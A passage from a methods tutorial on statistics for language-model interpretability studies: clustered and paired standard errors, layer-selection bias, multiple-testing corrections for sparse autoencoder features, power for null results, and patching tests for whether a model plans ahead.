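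Suppose, however, that the 40 contexts come from ten documents, four from each, and that a court case follows every context in four of the documents and no context in the other six. The four contexts from one document then provide no more information than one of them would. In effect, there are ten observations with four successes, and the Wilson interval widens to 17–69%.

Real documents are rarely this uniform, so a researcher needs a method that works for any degree of similarity within documents. The usual one is to resample whole documents:

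1. Draw as many documents as the data contain, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every context of each document drawn.
3. Recompute the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, resampling documents gives an interval of 10–70% for the rate, while resampling individual contexts gives 25–55%. The same reasoning applies to any group of related examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

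A formula can replace the resampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of item $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ items. In the example, the standard error is 0.155, exactly twice the 0.077 for independent contexts. The gap can be larger in real data. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one.

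Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 10–70%, slightly different from the Wilson interval. Intervals calculated this way can be too narrow when the sample is small. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling, were also too narrow, while Wilson intervals did well. With clustered questions and little data, even intervals based on the clustered standard error were unreliable. It is therefore unclear whether the rate in the example is above 10%, and the researchers should collect more documents. One context from each of 40 documents would be far more informative than four from each of ten.

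Ma and Rui resampled whole prompt pairs when they patched one layer at a time. But for patching all layers of Gemma-3-27B at the line break, they report a Wilson interval of 57–75%, which treats 100 samples from five pairs as independent. This interval is probably too narrow, but the difference from the other models is large enough to hold under either method.

### Comparing predictors on the same contexts

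The researchers also need an interval for the conditional gain. Some contexts are much harder to predict than others, so the average loss of each predictor is uncertain. The control's average loss and the combined predictor's average loss each have a standard error of about 0.027 bits. If the two losses came from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.027^2 + 0.027^2} \approx 0.038$ bits.

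Both predictors receive the same contexts, and their losses are mostly high on the same ones. The researchers should therefore subtract one loss from the other for each context, then compute the standard error of the differences. Miller recommends this for any comparison that uses the same questions.

The next table shows three methods applied to the gain of 0.016 bits. For the last row, we assume that each context outside the group of 40 comes from its own document.

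| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Losses treated as separate samples | 0.038 | −0.058 to 0.091 |
| Differences on the same contexts | 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Differences on the same contexts, grouped by document | 0.015 | −0.014 to 0.047 |

Pairing reduces the standard error to about a fifth of its unpaired value, and the interval no longer includes zero. Grouping by document then almost doubles the standard error, and the interval includes zero again. The last row is the one to report, although ten documents are too few to trust the exact limits of its interval.

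### Choosing the layer and position

So far, the example assumes that the researchers knew in advance which feature, layer and token position to test. Usually they try many combinations and report the best. If they choose it by its test score, that score will be too high.

Suppose probes on 30 layers all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the researchers test each on 200 examples. Chance typically moves each score by about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 67% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

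Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this bias in models that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its score on separate validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed the comparison between the chosen layer and the model's output layer. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the bias was only 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy. The bias may therefore be negligible, but readers can't assume so unless the study reports its size.

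Nested cross-validation avoids the problem:

1. Divide the documents into five parts and set one aside as the test set.
2. Using only the other four parts, train on three and score on the fourth, in turn, for every combination of layer, position and other settings.
3. Choose the combination with the best average score and retrain on all four parts.
4. Score it on the test set.
5. Repeat with each part as the test set and average the five scores.

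The selected layer may differ between the five rounds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including layer selection, rather than any one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* therefore reports how often each layer was selected over 50 splits.

The control predictor needs the same treatment. In the court-case example, this includes the 50-token window, because trying several windows and keeping the one that made the feature look best would weaken the control. Nedungadi and colleagues corrected both sides of their comparison. At first, they chose the best layer on the test data and took the best of eight text baselines, fitted on all the prompts. Their final baseline was a single version fixed in advance.

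### Correcting for the number of features searched

Sparse autoencoders make the selection problem worse because they have so many features. If a researcher tests 512 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about 26 will pass by chance.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature were irrelevant, by the number of features tested. In the court-case variant, the corrected value depends strongly on whether contexts from the same document are independent. The calculation assumes that an irrelevant feature has a true success rate of 10%, the rate for inactive contexts. If all 40 contexts are independent, the probability of at least 16 successes is about 0.0000006. Correcting for a search through 32,768 features raises this to 0.02, so the result still appears significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.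 If each of the ten documents instead succeeds or fails as a whole, the probability of at least four successes is 0.0128, and correcting for just four features raises it to 0.051, above the threshold.

Bonferroni's correction is strict. Researchers who want a list of promising features often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries in the list. They sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $k$ for which

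$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keep the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$, about 10% of the features they keep may be false discoveries on average. The p-values themselves must still account for the grouping of contexts by document.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses another method, knockoffs, which gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the target. A feature passes only if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy in a joint predictor. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features of Pythia-70M for a link to the sentiment of film reviews and kept 129, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries.

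The guarantee depends on how well the artificial copies match the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a questionable fit for activations that are often exactly zero. A feature can fail the test because its effect is small or because another feature provides the same information, so some of the other 75% of the features may carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't.

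Choosing the 512 features by their activity does not bias the test, because the choice doesn't use the sentiment labels. If someone first picked the 512 features most strongly related to the target, the correction would have to cover all 32,768 features. The correction also has to cover every layer and position searched.

A cleaner solution is to choose one feature using some documents and test it once on others. This avoids the multiple testing problem, provided nobody picks another feature after the first one fails.

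Correcting for multiple comparisons does not replace the other controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because the analysis lacked this correction. The paper reproduces the problem with 300 film-review sentences and an untrained, randomly initialised BERT, some of whose components correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A correction would remove these weak correlations. But a probe on the random network also beat chance, and some such effects are too large to be sampling error. Only a comparison with the random network can show that training did not produce them.

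### Reporting a result of zero

In the first version of the example, a court case followed 4 of the 40 active contexts without a recent legal topic, the same rate as for inactive ones. Does this show that the feature adds nothing?

That depends on how large an effect the data could have revealed. Suppose the researchers accept a false-positive rate of at most 2.5% and want to detect an effect four times out of five. With 40 independent contexts, they need at least 9 successes to rule out a rate of 10%, and the true rate would have to be about 27% for them to get that many four times out of five. With ten all-or-nothing documents, they need at least four successes, and the true rate would have to be about 48%.

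A test on ten documents would therefore usually miss a feature that tripled the rate from 10% to 30%. The researchers should report that they found no gain and that their test could reliably detect only a rate of about 48% or more. This result is far too weak to show that the feature contains no information about the next paragraph.

Miller's formula for averages gives the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the paired difference at the same error rates. The document-based standard error of 0.015 bits in the variant implies a smallest detectable gain of about 0.043 bits, well above the estimated 0.016. This calculation is best done before collecting the data, using a pilot study to estimate the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate the required number of items.

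Sampling more paragraphs from the same contexts gives a better estimate of each context's rate, but it doesn't show how much documents differ from one another.

### What a text reader and a patching test would add

Even if more documents confirm the variant, and the rate stays at 40% when the feature is active without a recent legal topic, the feature may still be detecting something in the text that the 50-token control misses. A text reader that sees the whole context could find it.

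For example, suppose the reader finds that some documents described a dispute much earlier:

| Dispute earlier in the document | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 of 32 (50%) | 71 of 142 (50%) |
| No | 0 of 8 | 0 of 568 |

The totals are still 16 of 40 and 71 of 710, but the feature again adds nothing. It would only be a better detector of disputes than the 50-token control. If the feature still improved on the reader's predictions, the researchers could say it contains information this reader did not extract from the text.

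A patching or ablation test can separately check whether the model's later output depends on the feature. The researchers could remove the feature from the contexts where it is active, let the model write many paragraphs with and without it, and compare how often a court case appears. As a control, they would remove another feature that is about equally active. If the share of paragraphs with a court case fell from 40% to 10% after the first removal and stayed near 40% after the second, the later output would depend on the feature. They should also check that the paragraphs remain fluent and on the same subject.

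Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why a strong predictive score can't replace this test. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of changing those features on another 1,755. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first for association hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the hidden states less.

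Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was general. They compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases where the removal had an effect. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how its output responds to small changes in the hidden states, had the right sign in 91–97%. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt.

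Researchers could use the gradient to choose which features to test, but it only measures how a small change affects a specified answer. They still have to generate the text to find out whether the model mentions a court case a paragraph later.

Even a successful removal would not establish planning in the strict sense. The feature might represent only a quarrel and lead the model to write about one, and the story might then lead from the quarrel to a lawsuit.

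### Judging a published claim

The table lists what to look for in a study. Each statement in the last column holds only for the models, data and controls that the study used.

| Check | Warning sign | What may be said if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and data split | The model only read other authors' texts, or one document appears in both training and test sets | The probe predicts the model's own output on new documents |
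| Source and difficulty | A predictor that sees only the dataset, template or question difficulty does about as well | These properties alone do not explain the score |
| Current token and position | The study compares the probe only with guessing | The probe uses more than the current token and its position |
| Local statistics and topic | The control sees only word frequencies or the last token | Common phrases and a continuing topic, as the controls measure them, do not fully explain the score |
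| Preparation or by-product | The same information would help with the next token | The model computes something that mainly helps later, which need not be a plan |
| Text reader or, for images, a detector on the unfinished picture | The reader is weak, or the researchers tuned it less than the probe | The hidden state adds information that this reader did not extract |
| Choice of layer, position and feature | The reported score comes from the data used to make the choice | The score is a fair estimate for new data of the same kind |
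| Uncertainty | The interval treats related contexts as independent, or the predictors saw different items | Differences between documents are unlikely to explain the gain |
| Changing the hidden state | There is no equally strong control change | Changing this information changes the later output |
| Words before the target | The study measures only the final word or event | If the state also represents the target and makes the run-up suit it, the model plans in the strict sense |
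| Result of zero | The study gives no smallest detectable effect and no task on which the method succeeds | An effect of the stated size or larger is unlikely |
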